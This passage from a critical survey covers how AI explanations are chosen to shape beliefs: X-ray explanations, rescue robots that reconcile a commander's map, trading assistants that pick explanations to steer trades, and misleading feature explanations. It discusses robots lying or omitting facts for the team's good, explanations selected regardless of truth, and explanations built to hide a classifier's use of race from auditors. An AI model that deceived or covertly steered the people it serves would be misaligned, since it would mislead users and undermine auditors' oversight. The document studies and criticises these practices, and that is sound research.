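In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) applied Bayesian Teaching to chest X-rays. The AI looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the participants were seven radiology residents and a medical student. Every explanation contained four X-rays: one in which the AI had correctly found the condition, one in which it had correctly ruled it out, a false alarm and a missed case. The system could choose which mistakes to show, but it had to show two, a restriction that someone trying to sell the AI would be unlikely to accept.

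After seeing the examples and saliency maps, participants correctly predicted the AI's diagnosis in six of eight cases on average. Their predictions followed the AI's diagnoses even after the researchers controlled for each participant's own diagnosis. No comparison group made predictions without explanations, so the trial didn't measure how much the explanations added.

In a second task, participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They certified it after 46 of 64 correct diagnoses and 25 of 64 wrong ones. Adding the examples to a saliency map made no reliable difference. Participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with it, and they gave agreement as a reason in 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications. If a doctor and an AI make the same mistake, the doctor has little reason to look for it, and explanations that faithfully show how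 the AI reached its answer may not give the doctor a reason.

### The same calculation with another target

The general rule works equally well for teaching a false answer. With two possible labels, the two forecasts add up to 100%, so a set of images with a 10% forecast for "flagpole" has a 90% forecast for "barn", and the worst set for teaching one label is the best for teaching the other. Someone who wanted to mislead people would only have to change the label in the formula.

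Suppose the network's maker wants auditors to think the network makes few mistakes. The maker could set the target for every photo to its true label. For the barn photo, the system would pick images that lead the auditor to predict "barn" and miss the network's error. The images would still be real, with the right category names.

This neutrality is standard in the wider field of machine teaching, which studies how to choose data that will bring a learner to a given conclusion. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use the same equations to describe a geologist choosing rocks to show her students and an attacker choosing emails to corrupt a spam filter. Both are treated as teachers looking for data that will lead a learner to the model of the world they have chosen.

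Their overview also shows why a true target belief isn't quite enough to make teaching honest. They distinguish an honest teacher, who must label each example correctly, from a lying teacher, who may use any label. Lying can sometimes produce the more accurate belief. Suppose y is always twice x, and the learner is a cautious algorithm that sees a single example at x = 1 and halves the slope it implies. It learns a slope of 1 if an honest teacher shows it y = 2, but the correct slope of 2 if a lying teacher shows it y = 4. Zhu and colleagues remark that lying may raise ethical questions in education. Bayesian Teaching, as tested on the photographs, avoids this problem because it chooses only from real images in the categories named on the screen.

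With that restriction in place, whether it is acceptable to choose examples this way depends mostly on the belief they are meant to produce. The four images that suggest "flagpole" are informative because the participant is asking what the network will say. If she were asking what the photo shows, the same images would push her towards a false answer, even though the forecast of their effect on her beliefs would be the same.

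### Is this still steering?

Someone might object that aiming for an accurate belief doesn't make the influence acceptable. The on-screen text described the images only as two examples from each category, without mentioning that the system had selected them to lead a learner to a particular answer. A participant could reasonably have assumed the flagpoles were typical, when the system was more likely to choose ones that resembled this barn. That counts against the method under the test for hidden influence.

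The trickery test gives a different result, since the researchers wanted the participant to form a belief they knew to be true. She was trying to reach that belief too, because her task was to predict the label, unlike a customer whose salesman has a different aim. Telling her about the selection probably wouldn't spoil its effect either, because knowing that the images pointed to the network's answer would give her more reason to follow them.

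But she might get the answer without learning anything about the network. The system uses the network's label to choose the images, so the images can give the label away. A message saying "the answer is flagpole" would score even higher on this measure. The experiment tested people with an explanation on the screen, not on new photos without one, so the results don't show whether people learned how the network classifies images or only used the explanations as hints. Someone who has followed 150 good hints may still be unable to audit the network alone.

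*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes Hase and Bansal's distinction between predicting an AI's output from an input and its explanation and predicting what the AI will do after someone alters the input. The second test is stricter because a hint about the original answer helps little unless it also gives information about how the AI works.

Recent work on language models uses similar tests to judge models' explanations of their own behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring such an explanation by how well an outside predictor can use it to anticipate the model's responses. For example, a model's explanation might be that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can use it to identify exactly where the model will refuse too much or too little.

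Aiming for accurate predictions doesn't guarantee them, though. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models trained to explain themselves, using five other language models in place of human readers. The explanations helped the weaker readers predict behaviour on altered inputs but made the stronger readers' predictions worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The researchers could detect this because they could check the predictions against what the models did on the altered inputs.

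Such a check covers only the belief it measures, and explanations can change other beliefs too. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions* studied explanations of how an AI's salary prediction would change if a fact about the person were different. Participants who saw them gave higher estimates of how strongly such factors affect real salaries, although the AI had learned only which factors correlate with salary. Their estimates of how well the factors predict salary were no higher than those of people who saw only the AI's prediction. A selection rule that scored only people's understanding of the AI would not have detected the change in their causal beliefs.

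## Robots that correct a person's picture of the task

The example images in Bayesian Teaching were always real, but a robot that explains its plan in words can say something false. Kambhampati's *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a robot searching a building after an earthquake while a commander outside follows it on the building's original map. Debris that the map doesn't show blocks the shortest path. The robot can clear the debris and take the path she expects, or take a different path and tell her about the debris.

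Telling her is an example of model reconciliation, a method Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). The candidate explanations are sets of corrections to the person's picture of the task. The user model is the robot's estimate of that picture, and the target is the belief that the robot's plan is the best available.

### The smallest set of corrections

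The robot's model and the person's model are both lists of statements about where things are, what the goal is, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The robot's plan is the cheapest one according to its own list. To explain the plan, a search starts from the person's list and changes one statement at a time, trying small sets of changes before larger ones:

> Find the smallest E for which C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E).

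Here H is the person's model, E is a set of corrections and π is the robot's plan. C is the cost of that plan under the corrected model, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan under that model. When the two are equal, the person can find no better plan than the robot's, and the search stops.

A truth constraint also limits the search, which may add a statement only if the robot's own model contains it and delete one only if the robot's model doesn't. This makes the robot sincere but not necessarily correct, since its model may contain mistakes.

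*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) uses a harder version of the rescue, in which rubble lies in several places and mentioning one heap doesn't explain the detour. Suppose the map shows routes of 10, 15 and 20 metres through a door on the left. Beyond the door, a separate heap of rubble blocks each route, so the robot takes a 30-metre route that avoids the door.

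| What the robot reports | Shortest route on the commander's corrected map | Does the 30-metre route look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 m | No |
| The first heap | 15 m | No |
| The first and second heaps | 20 m | No |
| All three heaps | 30 m | Yes |
| "The door on the left is blocked" (false) | 30 m | Yes |

Under the truth constraint, the shortest explanation that works is the report of all three heaps.

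Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on twelve standard planning problems. They simulated each person's model by deleting random parts of the robot's model. In the problems about stacking blocks and driving a rover, the two models differed in ten places, but one to three corrections were enough. In the delivery problems, the models differed in five places and the search needed four or five corrections, so it could leave out almost none of the differences. The search was also slow, taking nearly two hours on some of the block problems with ten differences.

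These tests assumed that the robot knew the person's model exactly and that the person could plan as well as the robot. Real people may overlook the 15-metre route or fail to see why a blocked corridor matters. Still, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites later studies in which people looking at maps understood explanations of this kind and thought them necessary.

### One false statement instead of three true ones

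Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a planner without the truth constraint could deceive people by giving explanations that contradict its own model. In the rescue, the one false statement about the door has the same effect as three true ones. If time or radio bandwidth is short, a search that counts only the number of corrections will select the false statement.

Either way, the commander ends up with the same correct belief about the route. But if she wrongly thinks the door is blocked, she may not send anyone to a room just inside it, even though the way there is clear and someone may be trapped. A test of whether she accepts the robot's plan wouldn't reveal this mistake.

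In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) explain that a robot could generate lies with the same search if it were allowed to make any change to the person's model. They note that the search would then have far more possibilities to consider, so telling the truth may take less computation. With ten real differences, there are 1,024 possible sets of true corrections, while a model with 30 statements that can each be on or off allows more than a billion sets of changes. But this is weak protection against lying, because the search tries single changes first and would find a one-sentence lie within its first 30 attempts.

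A lie also does more damage if the robot is mistaken. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a well-meant lie could lead to a bad outcome if a sensor is faulty or the robot overlooked something, and that people may judge a robot more harshly if it lied than if it made an honest mistake.

### What true corrections leave uncorrected

The robot's statements must be true, but the person's other beliefs can stay false. Suppose the commander wrongly thinks that a burst pipe has flooded the 20-metre route. The robot then needs to report only the first two heaps, because she has already ruled out that route. She reaches the right conclusion about the plan partly for a wrong reason, and the explanation is shorter because the robot leaves her mistake uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues say one could argue that a robot giving minimal explanations is lying by omission, since it may rely on people's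 false beliefs to keep the explanation short.

Chakraborti and colleagues offer a reasonable defence of such omissions, comparing them to a doctor telling patients less than she tells her peers and to schools teaching Newton's physics before Einstein's. A pupil who learns only Newton's laws has a false picture of the universe but can still work out where a ball will land.

In their own example, a minimal explanation stops working once the user learns more. The Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm, and the minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm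 also lowers the torso.

For such cases they define a monotonic explanation, one that still holds whatever else the person learns from the robot's model. In the Fetch example it consists of two facts, that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. In the flooded building it includes the third heap, so the detour still makes sense if the commander learns that the corridor is dry. In eight of the twelve test problems, the monotonic explanation was no longer than the minimal one, and in the other four it needed one to three more corrections. But the simulated people in those tests only lacked information, and none of them had an invented belief like the flood.

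Even a monotonic explanation guarantees only that this one plan will keep making sense. Someone who knows only the two facts about the Fetch could conclude that lowering the torso is enough and send the robot off with its arm out.

Minimal explanations could also make a bad plan look good. Suppose the 20-metre route is open, but the manufacturer wants the robot to take the 30-metre route to test its motors. If the commander thinks the shorter route is flooded, true reports about the first two heaps will convince her that the longer one is best. The truth constraint alone permits this. The 2017 method prevents it by also requiring that the plan be the best one in the robot's own model. Requiring a monotonic explanation would prevent it too, because no such explanation exists for a plan that stops looking best once she knows everything in the robot's model.

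### When the robot has the wrong picture

Model reconciliation as first designed only moves the person's model towards the robot's. RADAR, a planning assistant that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, lets people reject what it tells them. In one example, a fire commander asks why the suggested plan keeps notifying fire chiefs. RADAR replies that, according to its model, a chief must be alerted before anyone deploys big engines or rescuers. The commander accepts this for rescuers but rejects it for engines, so RADAR changes its own model and makes a new plan.

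This is close to rational persuasion, but the commander can veto only the corrections RADAR shows her, and a minimal explanation leaves out the differences that didn't affect the plan.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) extends this idea by proposing that people and robots correct each other in ordinary conversation, with a language model interpreting what they say. The paper argues that neither side is likely to start with a complete model of the task.

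### Do people accept white lies?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati surveyed 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to find out whether people would tolerate a robot that drops the truth constraint. The participants imagined a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. Of these participants, 49 imagined deceiving a human teammate, 48 imagined deceiving a robot, and 50 judged a robot that deceived its human teammate. All rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed with statements that the behaviour was fine because it helped.

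One scenario was the false statement about the door. Responses leaned towards agreement in all three groups, and about 60% of people approved when the teammate was a robot. The researchers then added that the team's actions would be replayed afterwards, so the teammate would probably discover the lie. After that, approval of lying to a human no longer prevailed, whether the liar was a person or a robot, but people remained positive about lying to a robot.

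In another scenario, someone tells a teammate that an area has already been searched and is clear, to steer them elsewhere. People were divided on this, and few were neutral. Neither the type of teammate nor the prospect of discovery made much difference. Across all the scenarios, people gave very similar answers about a robot deceiving a human and a human deceiving a human, but support for deceiving a robot was about 10 percentage points higher.

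The participants were most tolerant of an explanation that was true but unfaithful. The explanation was that the left and right parts of the building weren't connected in the upper part of the map. This was correct, but the planner hadn't reasoned in those terms. Only 15% of participants with a human teammate objected, and more than half approved. Approval was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation.

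Sreedharan and his co-authors read this research too generously when they later cited it as evidence that lay people seem open to deception by robots when it is guaranteed to help the team. Nobody in the survey played the person being deceived. Participants also read that the lie worked, which can't be guaranteed with a real robot, and support was strongest for lying to machines. Approval fell when the teammate would find out, which suggests that many people accepted the white lie only as long as it stayed hidden. Under the hidden-influence account, that counts against the lie.

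### The doctor's excuse

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, argue that a robot can deceive people without malice or a badly specified goal. If a robot correctly pursues the team's goal and has more information or computing power than its teammates, lying may be the best way to achieve that goal. They add that every case in their survey came from slightly modified versions of algorithms that Chakraborti had developed for cooperation.

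The closest human comparison for these robots is medicine, where doctors have long lied to patients for the patients' own good. A Hippocratic text advises doctors to conceal most things from the patient, and the nineteenth-century physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a patient should get only as much truth "as is good for him". Fewer doctors and patients now support this view, partly because it conflicts with consent. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a patient won her case against a surgeon who hadn't warned her of a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without having to prove that she would have refused the operation.

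Chakraborti and Kambhampati give two reasons why the medical excuse for deception doesn't fit robots well. First, placebos work only while patients trust their doctors, and that trust declines as deception becomes common knowledge. Most people who work with a robot will do so for a long time, so a lie that saves a few seconds today may lead them to distrust the robot in later emergencies. Second, a patient expects to regain her independence when the treatment ends, whereas a robot's teammate usually has no such endpoint to expect. They don't rule out all lying by robots, and they think that the stakes, such as lives lost in a rescue, could matter.

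### Learning what satisfies people

A robot often has no list of what a person believes. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, therefore replaced the list with a predictor trained on people's reactions. It forecasts whether someone who has received certain messages will find a given action by the robot understandable. The system then picks the set of messages with the lowest score:

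> cost of the messages + α × predicted number of puzzling actions

The number α determines how much communication the system should use to clear up a puzzling action. If each message adds 1 to the score and each puzzling action adds α = 2, a message that clears up three puzzling actions lowers the score from 6 to 1.

They tested the predictor with 45 people who watched a simulated warehouse robot. The robot carried a fragile box to an inspection station, which was also its charging point, although its battery was full. The researchers excluded seven participants who found nothing puzzling at the start and trained the predictor on the rest. It averaged 0.935 out of 1 on answers held back from training. It also predicted that telling people only that fragile boxes need inspection at the station would be enough, because they would infer that the box was fragile. By predicting such inferences,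 the method can find explanations shorter than the minimal ones.

All the messages in this experiment came from the robot's own model, but Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't require messages to be true. If users couldn't see the battery, a false message that it was low might satisfy them as well as a true one, and the formula would then score the two equally. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, warn that such explanations may become "whatever users find to be satisfying". Aiming for user satisfaction causes similar problems in language models.

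Designers can restore the guarantee by allowing only messages that agree with the robot's model. This is easy with a short list of prepared messages and harder when a language model writes them. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that uses a language model to predict where the user's picture of the world differs from its own, based on the user's question and the robot's records. This method doesn't require anyone to write down what the user believes, but a language model can produce sentences that the records don't support, so the designers would have to check each sentence against the records before the user hears it.

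## A trading assistant that picks explanations to steer decisions

A language model also writes the explanations for X-Selector, a stock-trading assistant, but nobody checks them against the system's records. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes X-Selector, which is designed to move people towards particular trades. It forecasts how much stock a user will buy or sell after seeing each possible set of explanations. It then shows the set whose forecast is closest to the trade that a separate program recommends, without showing the user that recommendation.

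### What the traders saw

Participants traded one company's shares on a website for 60 simulated days, starting with three million virtual yen. Each day they looked at the opening price and a price chart and entered a first order without help. The website then showed them a forecast with explanations, and they entered a final order. Comparing the two orders let the researchers measure how much the assistant changed each trade. The forecast came from StockAI, a neural network that takes an image of the chart as input. It gives a probability for each of three outcomes: the average price over the next five business days will be more than 2% above the day's opening price ("bull"), more than 2% below it ("bear") or somewhere in between ("neutral").

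The assistant had nine explanations to choose from each day. Three were saliency maps of the chart, one for each possible forecast. The other six were sentences written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images. Fukuchi and Yamada gave it the chart and asked for two sentences justifying each forecast. So when StockAI's forecast was a rise, the assistant also had two sentences in favour of a fall and two in favour of no change.

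The maps came from StockAI, but GPT-4V wrote the sentences from the chart alone, so they couldn't show why StockAI had made its forecast. A sentence might describe a real pattern that StockAI hadn't used. The same six sentences would have been available whatever StockAI had forecast, and each day four of them supported an outcome that didn't happen. They were therefore not faithful explanations, although participants saw them as explanations of the forecast.

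### From 512 combinations to one screen

The system can show any subset of the nine explanations, including all or none of them, which makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The rule for choosing among them is:

> Choose the x for which |E[d_u | c, x] − E[d_AI | c]| is smallest.

Here x is a combination of explanations and d_u is the user's trade. The context c includes the day, StockAI's forecast, the user's first order and her profit or loss so far. E is the expected value, or average. The target, d_AI, is the trade recommended by a policy, a program that turns StockAI's forecasts into orders. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the trader's assets grew. The formula is the general selection rule with a number of shares in place of a belief.

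The user model is a neural network trained on the orders of earlier participants. It estimates how likely the user is to change her first order, and by how much. Suppose she plans to buy 300 shares. If she sees one combination of explanations, the model estimates a 40% chance that she will switch to selling 200, a change of 500 shares. Its forecast is therefore 300 − 0.4 × 500, or 100 shares bought. A second combination raises the chance to 60%, which lowers the forecast to 0. If the policy recommends selling 50 shares, the first forecast is 150 shares away from the recommendation and the second is 50 away, so the assistant shows her the second combination.

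An average can differ from anything the user would actually do. If the policy had recommended not trading, the second combination would have counted as a perfect match, even though she would either buy 300 shares or sell 200.

The policy sometimes recommended buying when StockAI gave "neutral" or "bear" the highest probability. Fukuchi and Yamada count this as an advantage, because StockAI's probabilities were unreliable for deciding how much to trade and the policy had learned to interpret them. But it also means the system could choose explanations to push a trader away from the forecast on her screen without telling her why.

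### Good results when the forecasts were good

StockAI picked the right one of its three classes 47% of the time on shares it hadn't seen in training, compared with 33% for guessing. For the experiments, the researchers chose two 60-day periods from the history of one volatile company. StockAI was right 75% of the time in the first period, its best stretch, and 33% of the time in the second, no better than chance.

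The first experiment, which did not use X-Selector, compared four kinds of support. Participants came from Lancers, a Japanese website for small paid jobs, and could earn a bonus for trading well. A separate group later used X-Selector.

| What participants saw | StockAI 75% accurate | StockAI 33% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | Clearly the worst of the first four groups (41 people) | Worse than either group with a fixed set of explanations (38) |
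| The forecast alone | Slightly better than with all nine explanations (34) | No better than no support (34) |
| All nine explanations | Worse than with explanations for the likeliest forecast (39) | Best (31) |
| Explanations for the likeliest forecast only | Better than with all nine (40) | Second best in the first experiment (34) |
| X-Selector's choice | Better than either fixed set of explanations (39) | About the same as with explanations for the likeliest forecast (35) |

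The numbers for the first four groups add up to 291, the number of people who passed a comprehension check. 242 of them finished. The X-Selector numbers include only people who finished.

In the high-accuracy period, X-Selector changed people's trades in the intended direction. The researchers calculated the correlation between each participant's trades and the recommended ones. These correlations clustered around zero for people who saw all nine explanations or only the explanations for the most likely forecast. They were generally higher with X-Selector.

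X-Selector's users also ended up with more money, though they were behind for the first 16 days. The price rose until day 14, and the fixed strategy, which showed only explanations for the most likely forecast, showed explanations for a rise 12 days in a row. This may have encouraged people to buy heavily. When the price then dropped steeply, the fixed strategy showed the "bear" explanations, while X-Selector added "neutral" ones, which Fukuchi and Yamada think may have persuaded more people to sell. At other times, when the policy recommended a moderate purchase, X-Selector showed only the "bull" map and left out the sentences.

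These results are promising, but they come from a single price history, and the researchers report no statistical test of X-Selector's lead. The comparison groups also came from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to X-Selector or a fixed set of explanations.

The user model was trained on data from people who had traded the same shares on the same 60 simulated days, and the day was one of its inputs, so it could learn how people tended to react to each day. A real assistant couldn't do this, because nobody can collect reactions to a trading day that hasn't happened yet. Even with this advantage, the model's forecasts had an average correlation of only 0.43 with people's real decisions, which means they accounted for about 18% of the variation.

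The experiments also had no group that saw the recommended trade, so they can't show whether choosing explanations worked better than telling people what the policy recommended.

### When the AI was guessing

In the low-accuracy period, X-Selector did not move people's trades closer to the recommended ones or improve their results. Its users did about as well as people who saw only the case for the most likely forecast, and worse than people who saw everything.

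Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that the full set helped by offering several perspectives. It may also have made traders more wary, because they have little reason to trust an assistant that presents arguments for a rise, a fall and no change on the same day. Hiding some of the sentences makes the rest look more like evidence. This would explain why the full display did worse when StockAI was usually right and better when it was guessing.

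The researchers offer a more favourable explanation for X-Selector's failure to steer people, suggesting that participants may have noticed StockAI's mistakes and decided for themselves not to follow the guidance. That is possible, since participants could compare each forecast with the prices that followed. But the data would look the same if they never noticed any guidance and the chosen explanations failed to influence them. To tell which happened, the researchers would have had to ask participants what they had noticed, or show them the recommendation and count how often they rejected it.

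Going against the guidance didn't make people richer either. Among X-Selector's users in this period, the correlation between how closely they followed the recommended trades and how much money they ended up with was 0.048, close to zero. KAKEN's *説明可能AIはユーザをナッジできるか* ("Can explainable AI nudge users?"), the public record of the grant that funds this research, likewise reports that users' independent decisions did not necessarily improve their performance.

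Fukuchi and Yamada propose weakening the guidance and presenting explanations more neutrally when the AI is less accurate. This is sensible, but the system would have to detect the drop in accuracy as it happened. The researchers could identify the period of low accuracy because they already knew how the prices had moved.

### A robot that waves its arm

Fukuchi and Yamada's second system, DynEmph, changes only the emphasis on explanations, whereas X-Selector can hide them. In *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot* (2024), a robot accompanies GPT-4V's explanations for all three forecasts. To stress one, it raises the pitch of its voice, swings its left arm repeatedly and lights up the LEDs around its eyes. The system chooses which forecasts' explanations to stress, if any, by picking the combination that its user model predicts will bring the user's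 trade closest to the recommended one. The recommendation again comes from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) reanalyzed the DynEmph data in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* to see how individuals had reacted. Each participant had started with one million virtual yen and traded for 45 days. The recommended trades would have earned 90,000 yen, more than most participants made. Buying as many shares as possible on the first day and holding them would have lost 32,500 yen. The researchers sorted 51 participants into four groups by trading pattern.

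| Group | People | How they traded | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aligned | 16 | Stayed close to the recommended trades throughout | Highest |
| Cautious | 10 | Bought few shares, and not always when the policy recommended buying | Second |
| Delayed | 14 | Followed the recommendations in general but were slow to sell before losses | Third |
| Contrarian | 11 | Tended to do the opposite in the first half, then moved closer to the recommendations | Lowest |

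Fukuchi and Yamada consider the AI-aligned group a success for the robot. But they grouped participants by how they traded, and the recommended trades were profitable in this market. Anyone who traded similarly would have made money, with or without a robot. The grouping therefore can't show that the emphasis caused participants' trades to resemble the recommended ones.

The contrarians made up about a fifth of the participants. The researchers think this group trusted the system too little, and that the robot's emphasis may have pushed some of them the wrong way. They suggest a weaker nudge for contrarians and a stronger one for the delayed group when a decision is urgent. They also suggest that the robot repair the contrarians' trust by other means. The contrarians would have done better in this trial if they had followed the robot, but their distrust could have protected them from a less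 accurate AI.

### Is this a nudge that respects autonomy?

Fukuchi and Yamada call both systems Nudge-XAI, meaning explainable AI that guides users, without coercing them, towards a particular decision by biasing its explanations. They base it on libertarian paternalism, the idea that one may steer people towards better choices as long as they remain free to choose otherwise. They expect this approach to respect users' autonomy, prevent decisions that users haven't fully agreed to and let users avoid the AI's mistakes.

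*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), a critique of AI systems that arrange people's choices for them, separates this idea into a liberal half, which means not interfering with the choices objectively available to someone, and a paternalist half, which relies on a view of what is good for her. The paper calls it naïve to believe that nudging is a purely technical tool for improving welfare without reducing liberty.

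X-Selector meets the liberal condition, since participants could place any order they could afford. Fukuchi and Yamada also cite the variety of trading styles among DynEmph's users as evidence that the robot left people free. This variety shows only that the robot didn't control people completely, which is a low standard for respecting autonomy. People trade differently under almost any conditions, and a technique that shifted everyone's trades by the same amount would leave just as much variety.

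The paternalist condition is harder to meet. If StockAI is no better than chance, a policy that relies on its forecasts gives little assurance that the recommended trade is better than the one the user had in mind. Even a profitable policy may not suit a particular trader, because the reward was based on changes in assets, while a real investor might accept a smaller gain to avoid the risk of a large loss. This difference didn't arise in the experiment because everyone was told to make as much money as possible.

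Fukuchi and Yamada say they hid the recommendation to enhance users' autonomy. There is a case for this, because people might copy an explicit recommendation without thinking, whereas explanations give them something to think about. But a trader who sees "sell 200 shares" can reject the advice and track how often it turns out to be right. She can do neither when the advice is hidden. The researchers also note that X-Selector could easily show the recommendation always or selectively, so hiding it wasn't technically necessary.

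X-Selector therefore does badly on hiddenness. Participants knew that an AI was helping them, and the instructions covered the task, stock charts and the forecasting AI, but they couldn't see which explanations the system had left out or what trade it was aiming for. DynEmph's users could at least hear what the robot was stressing, though its target was hidden too. *Self++* (2026), a proposal for AI assistance in augmented and virtual reality, would require a system to mark its nudges as its own, tie them to the user's stated goals and let the user adjust their strength or opt out. X-Selector's target matched the goal participants had been given, but the system offered none of the other protections.

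X-Selector also selects explanations with indifference to their truth. The prompt asked GPT-4V to justify every outcome, whether or not the chart supported it, and the selection rule scores the justifications only by their predicted effect on the trade. On the day of the steep fall, X-Selector added the case for "neutral" only because this was predicted to bring people's orders closer to the target, without checking whether "neutral" was a reasonable forecast. It has no truth constraint like the one on the model-reconciliation robots, which could only make statements that agreed with their own models.

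Whether this was trickery is less clear. The researchers wanted participants to make money and had reason to think the recommended trades would help, unlike a broker who chooses explanations to earn more commission. But they did not require the beliefs that led to a trade to be true. On a day when StockAI's forecast made a fall more likely but the policy still recommended buying, a trader might buy because she read two sentences predicting a rise. She would then have made the trade the researchers considered best, but for a reason that was probably wrong according to StockAI's forecast. She might also believe that the sentences explained how StockAI had reached its forecast.

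The experiments measured trades and money rather than understanding, so they don't show whether X-Selector left people worse at reasoning about the market. The low-accuracy results suggest that it might have, because people made better decisions when they saw every explanation. A direct test would be to remove the assistant after 60 days and compare how well each group judged new charts, or to ask participants how often they thought StockAI was right.

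### Fitting the nudge to the person

A later study by Yang, Kagawa and Baba, *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (2026), found that in two of three tasks, people agreed more often with the same AI advice when its explanations emphasised criteria they already used. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) uses language-model explanations to encourage more sustainable choices.

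Fukuchi and Yamada are also moving towards personalisation, a natural step given their finding that the same guidance affects people very differently. Fukuchi's publication list at Tokyo Metropolitan University includes a 2025 paper on evaluating Nudge-XAI and a 2026 paper on simulating guidance that takes a stock trader's personality into account. *An Attempt at Data-Driven Simulation of Decision-Making Support in Human-AI Collaboration* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2026) also covers users' personal characteristics.

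Better personal forecasts could, however, take away the freedom that the contrarians exercised. Suppose the user model correctly predicts that a trader will buy whenever the robot stresses the reasons to sell. If the policy recommends buying, the selection rule will make the robot stress those reasons. She can still place any order she likes, and she may think she has ignored the robot, but she will have made the trade it was steering her towards.

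## Feature explanations altered to change a decision

X-Selector chose among explanations without altering them. Someone can also alter an explanation made of feature weights, because few users can check the numbers they are shown. But a designer who wants a particular explanation may not have to alter anything, since the standard methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output.

### Several explanations of one decision

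For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They said methods disagreed when they picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

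The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as going with their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou trace the problem to the fact that a complex model's decision usually has no single true reason, so each explanation method has to make its own assumptions about what counts as a feature's contribution. To illustrate this, they used ten algorithms to generate counterfactual explanations, which list changes that would have reversed a decision, for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no explanation, and the others gave widely different ones. One changed only the applicant's other investments, another only the entry for a bank account,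 and a third changed all fourteen entries, including the applicant's sex.

A lender could therefore get almost any feature into or out of an explanation by switching algorithms. It could also adjust an algorithm's settings, or rerun one that involves chance until it produced a convenient explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that the explanation would still be technically correct. In their example, a bank that favours one demographic group tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, but not that she would also have got it if she had belonged to the favoured group. This is paltering, and some software makes it easy by letting the provider list the features that an explanation may mention.

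Having several explanations can be useful when everyone has the same goal, as when a company's data scientists look for faults in their own model. It becomes a problem when the provider and recipient have conflicting interests. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would give providers fewer explanations to choose from, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

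### Hiding the features people object to

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could make people trust a classifier they would otherwise reject. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a classifier should use to predict whether he would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted.

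Next, they produced three explanations, each a short set of if-then rules that imitated the classifier's answers. Such rules can leave out race and still give nearly the same answers, because other facts, such as a postcode, may correlate with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match every one of a classifier's answers without using any of the same features.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's real rules or one of the explanations. They then said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

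| What the students saw | Share of answers matching the classifier's | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules that used race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules that used none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules that used jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

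These explanations targeted beliefs using a very simple model of the user. The researchers assumed that people would trust a classifier if its explanation was accurate enough, included the features they wanted and left out the ones they objected to. The explanations worked without any forecast of how individual students would respond.

The other six students could ask for further explanations, such as how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the classifier. Six people are weak evidence, but it makes sense that hiding a feature works less well on someone who can ask about it.

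### Learning which weights change a decision

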